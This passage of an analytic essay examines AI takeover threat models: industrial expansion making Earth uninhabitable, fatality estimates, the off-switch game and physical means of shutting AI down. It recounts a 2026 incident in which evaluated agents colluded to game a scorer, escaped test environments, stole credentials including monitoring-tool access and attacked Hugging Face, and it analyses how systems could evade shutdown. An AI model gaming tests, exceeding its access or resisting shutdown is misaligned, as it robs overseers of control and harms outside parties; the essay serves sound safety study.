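Hammond also objects that somebody has to buy what the factories make. If owners spent all their income on more capital, he argues, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. Binder replies that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But a tenfold increase is little more than three doublings, so this demand would sustain rapid growth for only a few years. After that, growth would depend on new kinds of consumption, or on governments that kept buying weapons to stay ahead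 of rivals.

Demand limits a company that has to sell its products, but an AI system that controlled an industry could build more computers for its own use. Hammond and Binder also measure different things. Binder counts physical output, while Hammond means GDP, which depends on what people value. Hammond argues that a planet made of diamond adds nothing to GDP if nobody is there to want it. If an economy built many machines that no person wanted, its physical output would grow, but Hammond would be right that its GDP had hardly grown.

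Hammond also doubts that present institutions would survive such rapid change, and thinks it would require large-scale violations of property rights. Governments could forbid it as well. Binder agrees that regulation will slow automation, but thinks it can't prevent it, because a country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than those that refused. He argues that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, and that some country would eventually allow one. That may be true in the long run, but in the early years that country would still need advanced chips, and the few countries that control their production could refuse to supply them.

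Growth could also stall because a few tasks still require people. Binder answers that if people had to do one task in twenty, workers displaced from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This assumes that the workers could learn the remaining tasks and live where the work is, which Lee doubts. A twentyfold increase would still be enormous, but an industry that stopped there would need people to expand further, and they could still stop it by refusing to work.

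### Possible and likely

In September 2026, Vasco Grilo reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, on an online forum. He commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. He is right about the growth rates. The tables show what an economy could do if AI could do all the work and owners reinvested the output, but they contain no evidence about whether or when either condition will be met.

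On the question of likelihood, Binder argues that competition would make countries and companies hard to restrain once the technology existed. This is a political argument, and the growth rates support it only by showing how much a country would lose by holding back. He is more cautious about the technology itself. *The AI Industrial Explosion* says that forecasting slow growth amounts to forecasting that full automation won't happen, and that that forecast may be right. Lee could accept every growth rate in the series and still expect self-sufficient AI to be decades away.

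## Directing the environment or destroying it

An industry that doubled every year or two would soon be big enough to change the whole planet, and whoever controlled it could either keep the land, air and water working or ruin them. One reason for hope is that an AI system would need a planet too. A system that still depended on people would probably doom itself by killing them, as AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* argues. Likewise, a system that used a river for cooling would have a reason not to let it dry up.

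But this gives the system a reason to protect only what it needs. Petillo points out in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* that people have some hope of not destroying nature because they would die with it and have seen local societies collapse after living out of balance with their surroundings. Machines that could run without people would need power, cooling and materials, but not breathable air, farmland or a mild climate.

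| | What people need | What machines need | Where the needs overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | About 21 percent oxygen | No oxygen, which corrodes metal; very clean air in chip plants | Engines that burn fuel use oxygen |
| Temperature | Weather that bodies and crops can stand | Chips usually below about 100 °C | Cool surroundings, which make cooling cheaper |
| Water | Fresh water for drinking and farming | Water for some cooling systems and for rinsing silicon wafers, much of it reusable | Clean fresh water, especially in dry regions |
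| Energy | Food, about 100 watts per person | Electricity | Sunlight and the land it falls on |
| Materials | Fertile soil | Silicon, iron, copper, aluminium | Metals for tools and buildings |

An AI system would have a reason to protect things people need if it needed them too. A system that ran on hydroelectric power, for example, would have a reason to keep forests on the slopes above its reservoirs, because soil washes off bare slopes and fills reservoirs with mud. It would lose that reason if dredging became cheaper than keeping the forests. It would have a reason to keep farms only as long as it needed human workers.

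### How much heat the planet can take

Heat shows how much the two sets of needs differ. Earth can lose the heat that machines give off only by radiating it into space. The physicist Thomas Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth*, works out the temperature at which the planet radiates as much energy as it takes in. For an average square metre of the surface,

F(1 − α)/4 + p = σT⁴

where F is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre), α is the share that Earth reflects (0.293), p is the heat that human activity adds, and σ is the same radiation constant as in the calculation for a Dyson swarm. The 4 is there because a sphere has four times the area of the disc that catches the light. Sunlight contributes 240 watts, which gives a temperature T of 255 K. The surface is about 33 degrees warmer than that because greenhouse gases trap heat.

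If the temperature T rises by one degree, each square metre radiates about 4σT³, or 3.8 watts, more. Warming the planet by one degree therefore takes 3.8 watts of added heat per square metre, or 1.9 × 10¹⁵ watts over the whole surface. That is roughly 100 times the energy people use now, so energy use would have to double six or seven times to reach it.

This leaves out feedbacks that add to the warming. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that, with such feedbacks, Earth radiates only about 1.2 watts more per square metre for each degree of warming, with a very likely range of 0.5 to 1.8. One degree of warming would then take about 6 × 10¹⁴ watts, which is 30 times present energy use, or five doublings of it.

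A few more doublings would be deadly. The climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that if the planet warmed by 11 or 12 degrees, most people would live in places that at times became too hot and humid for sweating to cool the body, which is fatal within hours. If each degree takes the same amount of heat, an industry that had already warmed the planet by one degree would reach that point after three and a half more doublings. Its chips would still work at those temperatures, though they would need more cooling.

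Murphy calculates that if energy use kept growing by 2.3 percent a year, Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. He intends this as proof that such growth must stop, not as a forecast. But that growth amounts to only about 14 doublings of today's energy use, which would take 14 years if industry doubled its energy use every year. The ocean would delay the warming, because its upper layer takes years to heat up and its depths take centuries. With such rapid growth, the machines could be giving off several times the deadly amount of heat before thermometers showed the danger. A system trying to keep its chips cool would have a reason to stop before the sea boiled, but not necessarily before the heat had killed most people.

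How much heat an industry adds depends on where its power comes from. A nuclear reactor releases about three watts of heat for every watt of electricity it delivers. Power beamed down from space adds one watt of heat for every watt delivered, plus losses in the air and at the receiver. Solar panels on the ground use sunlight that would mostly have warmed the ground, so they add heat only if they are darker than the surface they cover.

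Suppose an average of 250 watts of sunlight falls on each square metre, and a panel absorbs 90 percent of it and turns 50 watts into electricity. Farmland might absorb 80 percent, so a panel there takes in an extra 25 watts per square metre, or half a watt for each watt of electricity. Above dark forest, the extra heat is close to zero. Pale sand might absorb only 65 percent, which makes the extra heat 1.25 watts for each watt of electricity. In this example, solar power adds much less heat than nuclear power on all three surfaces, but in a bright desert it may add as much as power beamed from space.

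Solar power uses far more land than reactors do, though. Reactors that gave off enough heat to warm the planet by one degree, before feedbacks, would deliver about 640 terawatts of electricity. Solar panels delivering the same amount at 50 watts per square metre would cover 13 million square kilometres, nearly as much as all the world's cropland. Panels on farmland would add only a sixth as much heat as the reactors, but they would replace the crops. Computers in orbit with their own panels would avoid both problems, but they would have to be launched first.

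### Destruction as a side effect

A system could do all this damage without hostility towards people. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes one that destroys the human habitat by covering Earth's surface with solar panels, reactors, computing centres and rocket launchers, perhaps within days or weeks. Yudkowsky and Soares made a similar argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page that accompanies the book, they write that if people rush into building smarter-than-human AI, it will most likely consume Earth for resources while pursuing some other end. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

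In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives three more specific reasons. A system could burn living things for energy. Even if it didn't, they would freeze once it had enclosed the Sun to collect its light. And people who had built one superintelligence might build another, and killing them would be an easier way to prevent that than watching them forever.

The energy in living things is a weak reason to destroy them. Their total dry weight is about 1.1 trillion tonnes, and burning them would release about 2 × 10²² joules, as much energy as Earth absorbs from the Sun in two days. In a reply to Soares, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls this energy a rounding error. He also thinks that climate damage from rapid industrial growth matters much more than a Dyson swarm. The heat calculation supports this second point, since most inhabited places would become deadly after only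 eight or nine doublings of energy use, while using all the Sun's light would take about 44.

The risk of a rival superintelligence is harder to dismiss, because a system could lose everything to one. But another commenter replies that a system could assign several AI guards to each person, and that this would take few resources compared with keeping the person alive.

A review in Lawfare calls the central thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is (getting AI systems to have the aims people intend), whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

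### Whether sparing Earth would be cheap

Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that a system with enormous ambitions wouldn't leave Earth alone just because it could do without the sunlight Earth receives, which is only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can. If the system did care about people, the size of the Solar System would hardly matter, because human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone.

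Yudkowsky's argument also requires at least one AI system that would try to take all the sunlight. He expects one to exist because AI companies compete. If a company's AI escaped into the woods with a single solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, the company would call it a failure and build another.

The real loss would probably be larger than his figure because the Sun is a wide disc. To let the whole disc shine on Earth, a swarm at Mercury's distance would need a gap covering about one part in 70,000 of the swarm, and the gap would have to move with Earth. The same share of Arnault's fortune would be about $2.4 million. Collectors farther out could reduce the loss by catching the light that passed through the gap but missed Earth.

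Trading with the system might not secure people the sunlight they need. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything, but he assumed that both countries continue to exist. Suppose a plain feeds a thousand people whose combined work is worth 5 units a year to the system, while solar panels on the same plain would be worth 50. The system would gain ten times as much by taking the land as by trading with the people. Yudkowsky compares this with what happened to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960, after cars and tractors had replaced most of them.

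Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agrees that if a system had effectively all power and no motive to keep people alive, everyone would die. But in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, he argues that even a tiny motive might be enough for the system to spare them. He estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month. During that delay, the expansion of the universe would carry some distant galaxies out of reach, but he estimates that the system would lose well under a billionth of what it could eventually obtain. Preserving Earth's environment would mean giving up more than keeping people alive in shelters would, though probably still less than a billionth. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is only about $100 a year, and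 that people would spend much more than that on many minor goals, including the good treatment of fictional characters.

Greenblatt lists three situations in which a tiny motive to protect people would not be enough: the system might be impatient, it might never get around to such a low priority, or it might be competing with other systems. Competition can turn even a short delay into a lasting disadvantage. Suppose two rival systems start out equal and both double their industries every month. If only one pauses for a month to protect people, it will have half as much industry as its rival for as long as both keep growing at that pace. If both paused, they would lose almost nothing. Christiano considers conflict between AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

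Greenblatt and Christiano also measure what a system would lose by sparing Earth against resources that are mostly far from Earth. A system that couldn't yet build much in space would have to measure the loss against Earth's land, about a third of which is farms and pasture. Leaving them alone might mean giving up a third of the solar power it could otherwise collect. The loss becomes small only when the system can expand elsewhere, and the system might do most of the damage before then.

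They also disagree with Soares about how likely a system is to care about people. Soares thinks that making a system care even slightly, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving alignment completely. He adds that a system that cared about something similar to people might replace them with its own improved version. Christiano expects AI systems to develop messy preferences, and doubts that anyone can be confident they would be completely indifferent to the civilisation that created them. Greenblatt estimates about an 85 percent chance that a system would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. A commenter who shares many of his intuitions puts the chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent.

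Greenblatt calculates from his guesses that if misaligned AI systems took over, about half of all people would die on average, with a 25 percent chance of extinction. These figures include deaths from the takeover itself. The calculation shows which assumptions matter, but there is little evidence for any of the numbers, as the commenter's much lower guess shows.

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin doubts that people would die passively as a side effect of industry. He thinks they would fight back, so he expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. The heat calculation gives some support to his doubt, since to die passively people would have to tolerate several doublings of industry on land they were using.

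In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 report from the research organisation RAND, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon could not show that AI would definitely be able to cause human extinction in any of the scenarios they examined, but they could not rule it out either. They concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction: the aim of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running without them. If the argument about side effects is right, the aim is not necessary, because a growing industry could make Earth uninhabitable without anyone intending it.

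### Selection among machine parts

Forrest Landry, a philosopher, and Remmelt Ellen, who has explained Landry's work to AI safety researchers, argue that self-sufficient machines would eventually make Earth uninhabitable whatever their goals were. Their theory, which Ellen presents in *The Control Problem*, is called substrate-needs convergence. It applies only to machine ecosystems that can sustain themselves over long periods, according to *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to a series of posts on the theory. Petillo, who summarises the argument without endorsing it, divides it into nine steps, which reduce to six:

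1. No system can observe, predict and correct everything that its parts do.
2. Machines that maintain themselves have to keep repairing, replacing and reprogramming their parts, so new variants keep appearing.
3. Some variants happen to have effects that help them last or multiply. For example, a mine's control program that orders too many spare parts might survive a shortage that shuts down other mines, and then spread to the mines that replace them.
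4. Such variants become more common, even if they don't serve the system's original goals.
5. No possible amount of control can hold them back indefinitely.
6. Machines and living things need different conditions, so as these variants spread, they change the planet until nothing can live on it.

Petillo says that proving the fifth step is beyond the scope of his post, and supporters and critics treat it as the crux. Suppose one control program in a million orders too many parts, and these programs multiply 1 percent faster than the others in each generation of equipment. After about 1,400 generations, they would make up half of the total. But if inspections removed 2 percent of them in every generation, they would become rarer. Landry and Ellen have to show that the inspections must eventually fail.

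One objection is that a single AI system without competitors wouldn't be subject to natural selection. Petillo treats such a system as a population of components and compares their spread to cancer, in which some of a body's cells multiply at its expense. But cancer also shows that larger bodies can evolve stronger defences. Elephants have many more cells than people but are less likely to die of cancer, perhaps partly because they carry about 20 copies of a gene that stops damaged cells from multiplying, while people carry one. Elephants evolved these defences because cancer kills elephants, but if a change in the machines harmed only forests and people, selection might not favour any defence against it. People, or a system that still cared about them, would have to build the defence deliberately.

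Error correction could be part of such a defence. Suppose a machine stores three copies of a goal, and each copy independently has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a particular error. If the machine follows the version found in at least two copies, it has about a three-in-a-trillion chance of following the error. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that digital error correction would make unwanted changes to an AI system's stored goals extremely unlikely. In the discussion of Petillo's post, a supporter of the theory accepts that this works for individual bits, but doubts that it works for a system that keeps learning and changing its own code. Even a perfectly copied goal could lead to different behaviour if the system or its surroundings changed.

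A critic in the same discussion answers that engineers already run complicated systems with very low failure rates, and use backups so that small errors cancel out instead of building up. A supporter replies by citing the door panel that blew out of a Boeing airliner in flight in 2024, even though two earlier crashes had led to tighter controls. This shows that more control doesn't catch every mistake, but also that mistakes don't have to spread, since the American regulator grounded 171 similar aircraft until airlines had inspected them.

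*On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* argues that a barrier between machines and living things would have to be perfect forever, because machines that got through even one small hole would consume the whole biosphere. This assumes that nobody could repair the hole in time. Failure also isn't certain just because the future is unlimited. A barrier with a 1 percent chance of failing each century would probably fail within 7,000 years, but if that chance halved every century, the total risk would never exceed 2 percent.

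The timescale is also unknown. Landry estimates less than 500 years, because machines can copy code and replace hardware much faster than organisms reproduce. One critic suspects that any proof would have to assume infinite time, in which everything possible eventually happens. Petillo replies that the arguments he is summarising do not depend on that assumption. But the formal work is hard to check. The reading list for Horizon Omega's *Limits to Control Workshop* describes a paper on control limits and another on a logical framework as forthcoming.

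The sixth step needs more support too. The heat needed to melt silicon would kill a person, but factories already melt it in closed furnaces while people work nearby. The needs of machines and people conflict only when machines use so much land or give off so much heat that people can't avoid the effects. That depends on how large the industry becomes, and people or machines could limit its growth. The theory is therefore a good reason to worry about a self-sufficient industry that nobody supervises, but it doesn't prove that such an industry must destroy life.

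### Two precedents

Living things have changed the whole planet before without intending to. Cyanobacteria, microbes that use sunlight to grow, give off oxygen as waste. Until about 2.4 billion years ago, the air contained less than a thousandth of a percent of the oxygen it has now. As oxygen built up, it poisoned many microbes that had evolved without it.

Cyanobacteria transformed the atmosphere without having goals, but adding the oxygen took hundreds of millions of years. The oxygen ruined the environment for some organisms, but it also made animal life possible. Nobody knows how many species died out, because microbes leave few fossils. Many microbes that can't tolerate oxygen still live in mud and in animals' intestines.

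People have changed the planet much faster. In *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (2020), Emily Elhacham and colleagues calculated that the mass of things people had made and were still using passed the dry mass of all living things in about 2020, give or take six years. In 1900 it was about 3 percent of the dry mass of living things. It had doubled roughly every 20 years, and people were adding about 30 billion tonnes a year. At one doubling a year, the same growth would have taken five years instead of more than a century.

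Mass is a poor measure of damage. Most of this material is concrete, gravel, brick and asphalt, and a tonne of concrete in a city may do less harm than a few grams of poison in a lake. But people built all of it while depending on nature for food, water and air. That dependence gave them a reason to protect nature, yet they still cleared forests and drained wetlands whenever the benefits seemed to outweigh the harm. An AI system that shared some of people's needs might do the same.

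### Keeping the environment intact without people in control

A system could also keep the environment in good condition and still decide what happens to it. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a future in which AI systems let people survive, and perhaps flourish, on a limited share of resources. This requires the systems to care about people a little, as people might care enough about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses not to want it to die out. Greenblatt points out that a system with a very small motive to keep people alive might instead keep them in a shelter while it boiled the oceans.

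The New Forest in England is a small-scale precedent. William the Conqueror made it a royal hunting ground around 1079. Forest law protected the deer and their habitat, and punished villagers who hunted the deer or fenced their own land to keep deer out. Much of the heath and woodland still exists, and the area is now a national park. The land stayed healthy, but the king had decided how it would be used, and the villagers bore much of the hardship.

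An AI system that controlled the dams on a river might keep the water clean enough for salmon and supply every town with drinking water, while reserving the rest to cool its data centres. An ecologist might find the river healthier than it had been under human management. But if the towns voted to use more of the water for their farms and the system kept the gates shut, it would dominate the river. The towns would also depend on the system to keep protecting the salmon and supplying their drinking water, and would have no way to make it do either.

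## Whether people could still switch the system off

People in the towns on that river might still send someone to cut the power to the system's data centre. The seventh and last claim in the chain is that people could not reverse machine control, whether by cutting the power or by any other means. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that switching a system off works only if people notice the danger in time, can find and reach the machines responsible, and can stop them without causing greater harm. Hadfield-Menell adds in a set of slides, *The Off Switch*, that the system may resist being switched off.

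### Five physical holds

People can stop an AI system, or at least slow it down, in five physical ways.

| Hold | What it can stop | How fast | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Every machine at a site | Seconds at the site's own switches; a day or more if people cut only the grid connection and generators take over | Power stations on the site; other sites that can take over the work |
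| Access to buildings | Any server, cable or cooling pump that people can reach | Minutes if staff are inside; days if police need a warrant | Sites that are abroad or that nobody knows about; robots in place of staff |
| Ownership of chips | Any job on the owner's machines, without anyone entering the building | Seconds to minutes | Many separate owners; customers with false names; intruders in the owner's control software |
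| Repairs | Nothing at first, then more and more machines as parts fail | Months to years | Spare parts, tougher equipment, repair robots |
| Supply of new hardware | Growth, and eventually the replacement of worn-out chips | Years | Stockpiles; chip plants that run without people |

The ways to stop a system within minutes work on only one site or one owner at a time. If a system ran at 200 sites and people shut down 95 percent of them, it could copy itself from the remaining ten to any machine that came back on. To prevent this, power companies and police in many countries would have to act at about the same time.

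Every site depends on repairs and new chips, so an AI system would find it much harder to escape people's control over these. But withholding them would work too slowly in an emergency, because many of a data centre's servers could keep running for years without either.

An owner normally stops a job by sending a command, but an intruder with administrator access could block the command or start the job again. Pulling out the power cable works whatever the software does, as long as someone is in the building and knows which cable to pull.

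### Who needs whom

Even if the off switch works, people may lose too much by using it. Let C be what they lose by switching the system off, H the harm they avoid if a warning is right, and p the chance that it is right. Switching off is worthwhile if p × H is greater than C. If H is 1,000 and C is 10, p only has to be above 1 percent. If C rises to 300, p has to be above 30 percent, and people may not have enough evidence for that until it is too late.

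Whether people could still switch the system off depends on how much they and the system rely on each other. Take an AI system that helps to run a country's power stations. If the system relies on people but they don't rely on it, human dispatchers still control the grid and use the system for advice. Switching it off might raise fuel bills a little, so people can act on even a weak warning. The system can't put much pressure on them, because they can manage without it.

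Suppose people and the system need each other. The dispatchers have left and the system balances electricity supply and demand by itself, but people still repair its servers and make its chips. If each side stopped working for the other, homes would lose power within seconds, while the servers would take years to wear out, so people would probably give in first. Their quickest threat would be to cut the system's own power, but that could black out the country.

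If people and the machines don't need each other, the machines have their own power stations and repair robots, and people run a separate grid. People would lose no services if the machines stopped, but would no longer have an easy way to stop them. They would have to destroy power stations that the system might defend, so C would be the losses from that fight. The system would also have no practical reason to keep people alive.

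People would be in the worst position if they depended on the system for electricity and it could run without their help. They would have to fight to switch it off, and they would lose their electricity if they succeeded.

A law that lets a minister order a shutdown could have the same wording in all four situations. While the dispatchers are still at work, the minister can use it on an ordinary day. Ten years after the last of them retired, the same order would cause a national blackout, so the minister would probably not give it. If the machines had become self-sufficient, they could keep running despite it. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that organisations can keep both the legal authority and the physical access to stop a system while losing any workable alternative to it, and that the important question is whether people can reverse the arrangement in practice. The Ukrainian grid operators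 could still do so by hand in 2015.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability got out of their isolated test environments. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release.

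OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI's security team repaired the damage and let the tests resume. The people handling the outage didn't know what the other team had seen in May.

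The attack on Hugging Face began a few days later. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. On 19 July, 22 days after the alert in June, another alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the runs. OpenAI connected the runs to the attack the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that the company found out when it asked for some credentials to be cancelled and learned that they already had been.

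METR and the research organisation Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and how they reasoned. They found that about 1,200 agents had worked together to cheat on the test, and that about 700 of those joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the most common motive for joining, according to the agents' reasoning, was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Other motives were to get the solution to a particular task, or to get credentials and computer access that the group could share.

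The agents' written reasoning may not reveal everything that influenced them, but it fits the argument that a system can seek access to machines as a means to an ordinary goal. Here the goal was a better test score, which the agents didn't achieve. OpenAI says most of them already had the answer they needed and attacked Hugging Face because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had got it. Some other agents recognised that the group was attacking real systems and refused to take part.

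The incident is mildly reassuring about physical control. OpenAI controlled the machines the agents ran on and could stop the runs once it decided to. But by then the agents had administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Agents with such access might be able to interfere with an alarm or a stop command. Stopping the runs also couldn't undo what had already happened, such as the download of four private code repositories from Hugging Face.

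Detection was the weaker part. OpenAI says that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is probably an optimistic guide to future incidents, because OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying this one, and the next may look different. METR and Redwood Research did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, and nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July.

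In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. On 26 August it was still holding back its largest planned run of this kind. It said its safety work had caused significant costs and delays to its research.

The pause shows that a leading developer can stop its own work when it is worried enough. But both the pause and the July shutdown caused relatively little disruption, because nobody outside OpenAI relied on the research model and the company's existing products kept running. If the same agents had been scheduling deliveries to hospitals, the staff on call in June would have had an even stronger reason to let them continue.

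### Why a system might leave its off switch alone

Cutting the power is much easier if the system doesn't try to prevent it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a system would have a reason to leave that decision to a person. The game is a precise version of co-author Stuart Russell's proposal for machines that are uncertain about what people want.

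In the game, a system can take an action that has some value U for a person. The system's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it has incomplete information about U. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Switching off has a value of 0.

Suppose a system that runs a dam is considering releasing water. It thinks there is a 60 percent chance that this would prevent a flood, which is worth +10, and a 40 percent chance that it would waste a town's drinking water, which is worth −20. Acting without asking is worth

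0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

on average. If the system waits for someone who always judges correctly, the person allows the release when it is good and prevents it when it is bad. That is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6

so the system does best by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better whenever the system thinks U might be positive and might be negative. The person's decision gives the system information that it lacks.

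The advantage of asking disappears if the system is certain what the release is worth. If it knows the value is +10, it gets +10 whether it acts alone or waits for a person who always judges correctly. If the person might make a mistake, the system does better by acting alone.

Human error can also remove the reason to wait, even when the system is uncertain. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. In the dam example, waiting for the person's decision is then worth 6 − 14e, which falls to zero when e reaches 3/7, or about 43 percent. Above that, the system switches itself off, because waiting would be worth less than zero and, at its level of confidence, acting alone would be worth −2.

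| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting alone | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which the system stops waiting | What it does instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | +6 | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 90% | +7 | +9 | 18% | Acts alone |
| 99% | +9.7 | +9.9 | 2% | Acts alone |
| 100% | +10 | +10 | 0% | Acts alone |

A system that is 99 percent sure would therefore bypass anyone who makes the wrong choice more than about one time in fifty, even if its confidence was misplaced.

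A fixed error rate is a simplification, since people usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for this. If the system's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, π′ is the slope of π, and E is the average over the system's beliefs. C is the event that the person overrules the system's best guess. The first term is large if the system is very uncertain and the person's choices depend strongly on how good the action is. The second term is what the system would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. If the person's choices did not depend on U, only the second term would remain.

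Sometimes a system should ignore the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. Thorstad likewise argues that researchers should say when they want a system to accept shutdown. But a very capable system might come to judge that adults can't be trusted with the switch either.

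Designers can't solve this by making a system as uncertain as possible. A system that has to ask about everything is little use, and the game's model suggests that the loss grows as the system has more actions to choose from. A grid controller that adjusts power stations every few seconds couldn't wait for a person's answer each time.

Another problem arises when the system and the person know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to such cases and proves that a system may have a reason to disable its switch even if the person is perfectly rational. In this model, the system always defers to someone better informed than itself and never to someone less informed. A system that reads every sensor on a grid would usually know more than its operators. Even giving the operators more information can make the system in the model less willing to defer.

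The game also assumes that the system is trying to do what is best for the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that nobody knows how to ensure this, and proposes a way to modify any goal so that a system with the modified goal accepts shutdown and neither prevents nor causes the button press. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead gives the system a small set of separate objectives and proves that they are enough in an adapted version of the game. These proofs are about idealised agents, and to use either design, developers would still have to train a real system to have exactly those goals.

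*The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that systems will usually have settled goals and so lack the uncertainty that would make deferring to people worthwhile. It acknowledges that Christiano instead thinks a system roughly willing to accept correction will tend to become more willing. No experiment or proof has resolved the disagreement.

Thorstad notes that Nate Soares and colleagues' original 2015 definition of a correctable system also requires the system to repair its shutdown button if the button breaks. In a data centre maintained by robots, the off switch would keep working only if the robots looked after it.

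### What the halting problem rules out

If people can't be sure that a system will accept shutdown, they might try to check in advance whether it is dangerous. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no single procedure can make this check correctly for every possible program.

Their proof uses a result from the 1930s known as the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run forever, and Alan Turing showed that no procedure can tell which will happen for every program and every input. Now suppose that someone had a perfect harm checker, which could say of any program whether it would ever harm people. They could take any program T and write a new one that does two things:

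1. Run T in isolation, where it can't affect anything.
2. If T finishes, do something harmful.

The new program harms people only if T finishes, so the harm checker could be used to determine whether T finishes. The same method would work for every program. Turing proved that no general method can determine whether a program finishes, so a perfect harm checker can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that containing a superintelligence is an incomputable problem, assuming it could run any program. Some accounts of the result went much further, including the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, which says that controlling such a system would be fundamentally impossible.

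The theorem doesn't show this. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, points out that engineers need to check only the program they have built, not every possible program. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers have already proved that certain operating systems do what their designers specified. They could also design an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. CSER adds that a complicated system may still be very hard to predict in practice, even if no theorem rules out predicting it.

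The theorem also depends on a strict definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues call a system containable if some method stops it whenever it would cause harm and allows it to act otherwise. A method that sometimes stops harmless programs doesn't count. But people may be willing to accept false alarms, and a timer that cuts the power every midnight can stop a program without predicting what it will do. The timer would work if the program had no copies elsewhere and couldn't tamper with the timer or do its damage before midnight. Whether those conditions hold depends on buildings, cables and access, which the theorem doesn't address.

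Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate checks are possible, with an error rate that might be very small but would never be zero. Even a tiny error rate could matter if one failure were irreversible, so a check is safer if people can still switch the system off when the check is wrong.

### Proposals for keeping the hold

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would help people keep the ability to switch an AI system off. The simplest is to plan how to stop a system and then practise doing it. Sienicki and Sienicki write that a shutdown plan should specify what to stop, who can give the order, how other systems will react and which services must continue by other means.

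OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind after the July incident. When its monitoring raises one of the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, the staff on call let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have to pause a run if they were still unsure after half an hour. False alarms will therefore sometimes interrupt harmless work. The rule covers OpenAI's own runs and depends on the company to enforce it.

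OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown automatically. That would be faster than waiting for people, but the shutdown mechanism would have to be out of the system's reach. Since the agents obtained credentials for a monitoring tool in July, putting the mechanism on separate hardware, with its own power supply and no connection to the agents' network, would be safer.

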